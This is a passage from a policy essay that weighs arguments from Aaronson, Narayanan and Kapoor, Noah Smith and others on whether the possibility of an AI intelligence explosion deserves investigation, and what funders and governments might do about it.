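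Nordmann's remedy supports investigating the Singularity claim. He complains that the editors of a book on human enhancement made practical suggestions without first recommending that somebody find out what new capabilities to expect. He contrasts this with how people responded to the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues: they asked whether the trend would continue and whether anyone could stop it. For AI, the same approach means studying whether research is speeding up before debating life after the Singularity.

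His advice works less well when preparation takes longer than the warning allows. A country that waits until it is certain of a flood won't have time to build a dyke. So it makes sense to do some work on the "then" while the "if" is still open, as long as people take that uncertainty into account when deciding how much to spend.

### Aaronson in 2008

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson gave a more personal reason for ignoring the Singularity. He didn't spend his life on it for the same reason he didn't spend it on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. Much easier questions had to come first, and nobody could answer those either. He thought there was "relatively little worth saying about the Singularity", and that others were already saying it well. He was happy for a few people to devote their lives to the subject, as a few should to asteroids, leaving everyone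 else free to do something different. If forced to guess, he expected human-level AI to take many more centuries or even millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He said that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. This is a good objection to "centuries or millennia", but a weaker one to Aaronson's decision about how to spend his own time, because someone who doesn't know how far away AI is may still not know how to make progress on it.

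Aaronson's decision to leave the subject to others was reasonable in 2008, when there was no AI-assisted research to measure. His rule was to look for an easier question that has to be answered anyway, and by 2026 there is one in how much AI speeds up AI research. Whether it makes sense to leave the subject to others also depends on how many others there are. METR's study of Anthropic took only about six months of one person's work. With so few people doing this work, one more could add a lot.

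Aaronson himself found something useful to do in 2022, when he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Later that year he lectured on one of his projects there, a hidden statistical watermark that would help people recognise text written by a language model. His move shows that he no longer thought the safety of advanced AI was too remote for him to work on, though not that he had come to expect a Singularity.

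### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for giving the Singularity less attention. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They expect AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades, because developers first have to turn new capabilities into products, and people and organisations then have to adapt to them. Factory owners, for example, gained little by replacing their steam engines with electric generators. According to Narayanan, they took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

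This is a good argument against expecting a laboratory breakthrough to transform the economy quickly, but it doesn't tell us whether the breakthrough is coming. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thinks we should take that possibility seriously, though he isn't very worried about it. So even if the leading advocate of the normal-technology view is right, somebody needs to keep checking for such a discontinuity.

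Narayanan also has reasons to think the exception isn't close. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures, he points out that delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating the whole process, and making faster progress are different things, and that none is an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster than before. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would continue to limit the pace. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from teams that write software for customers. The studies at Anthropic and OpenAI are more direct evidence about AI research.

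He and Kapoor also argue that governments shouldn't base policy on unreliable probabilities. A good forecasting record doesn't make the probabilities reliable, as they show with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another gives the same probabilities except that they never go below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. They estimate that telling the two apart would take roughly a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster can therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record.

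Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They argue that restrictions on AI development fail this test and would probably increase the risk. A reader, Aryeh Englander, objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. He also asked why a policy shouldn't have to do well if the risk is high.

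Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two sides differently because they think a state should be able to justify limits on people's freedom to those who reasonably disagree, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the limits. That seems right for a ban on AI models that people already use, but it hardly applies to an inquiry, which would take some staff time and require companies to give up some secrecy. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that fears about mass unemployment and threats to humanity's existence are valid, and that he is glad people are studying them.

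### Would the answer change anything?

Noah Smith, who published Naam's case against an explosion, doubts that the dispute is very useful. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that if an explosion is possible, it will happen whatever governments do. Halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2032 to 2037, say, or from 2028 to 2030, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange a complete halt. He also thinks that rapid progress without an explosion might be just as dangerous. He notes that nobody counts AI's rapid rise in mathematics since 2023 as an explosion, but says that at this rate AI will outdo people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

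Smith is right to ask this, because an inquiry is worthless if every possible answer leads to the same decision. Here, though, the answers lead to different decisions. If progress stays steady, inspectors who visit each AI company once a year may keep up. If three years of progress could happen in six months, they might arrive after it was over, so governments and companies would have to agree beforehand on when to stop and who decides.

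A delay of five years also seems more valuable than Smith suggests, since it is longer than the time since ChatGPT came out. His claim that research on controlling AI would immediately fall behind assumes a very sudden explosion. On Chan and colleagues' estimates, it would take about 17 months for progress to become ten times as fast as today. That is a short time, but enough to act if people have prepared.

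Smith is more persuasive about steady progress. He notes that technologies tend to spread quickly once they are useful enough to adopt, so each one gives an industry a short burst of growth. Workers in that industry could face a sudden upheaval even if AI improved at a steady pace. Preparations that help in either case, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, can begin before the dispute is settled.

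### Sceptics, funders and governments

Individual sceptics can't usually expect to change AI policy, so they have little reason to spend months on the subject for the public's sake, but they do have their own decisions to make. Narayanan told his audience of AI researchers that people who expect AI to replace them may try to get rich quickly before their skills lose value, while people who expect it to amplify their abilities should be building skills. Either choice could leave them worse off if it is wrong. It seems enough to spend a few evenings reading a good proponent and a good critic, then write down a probability for the Singularity and a result that would change it. A sceptic can reasonably forget about the subject until such a result comes in. A columnist or adviser should do more, because other people rely on what they say.

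Unlike individuals, a research funder can pay for new evidence. It should look for studies that could change somebody's decision and that AI companies won't pay for or publish. It can also proceed in stages, starting with a survey of research managers, which might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. If the managers said that AI had hardly changed their pace, the funder could stop there. If they reported a large effect, it would pay for a randomised trial next. Some of the money should go to researchers who expect to find no effect, because they will look hardest for mistakes in a positive result.

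Only governments can restrict what companies build or force them to hand over records. Restrictions call for more evidence than demands for records do. A 5% chance of an intelligence explosion might justify demanding the records, but it would be a weak basis for a ban that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

*Radical Optionality*, a proposal on the website of the legal research group LawAI, recommends preparing for a broad range of scenarios. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years as much as farming or industry did, but that the form this would take is deeply uncertain. It also assumes that governments will have to oversee the technology to some degree, which would require experts and institutions they can't create quickly. Preparing early is sensible as long as the new institutions would have useful work even if AI progress slows down,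 such as testing the systems already in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite but reach a partly similar conclusion. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) responds to a writer who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restricting what companies may release. They prefer to make society more resilient, though they admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in this. Both proposals would better prepare a government without requiring it to settle on a probability.

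There is also some agreement on where stricter rules might begin. Narayanan thinks people could lose control if AI ran the entire research process without them, and that regulation would do better to target such automation than computing power or superintelligence. He quotes a statement by OpenAI that such a process "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. A government could adopt a rule now that requires a company to notify inspectors before it removes the last people from the process. If Narayanan is right that an intelligence explosion isn't near, the rule will be a very small burden.

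Even a worthwhile inquiry could finish too late to be useful. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If there is a 50% chance that he is right, and the $20 million inquiry takes two years, its expected gain falls from $200 million to $100 million. It would be better to ask for a first report within three months, based on records the companies already have.
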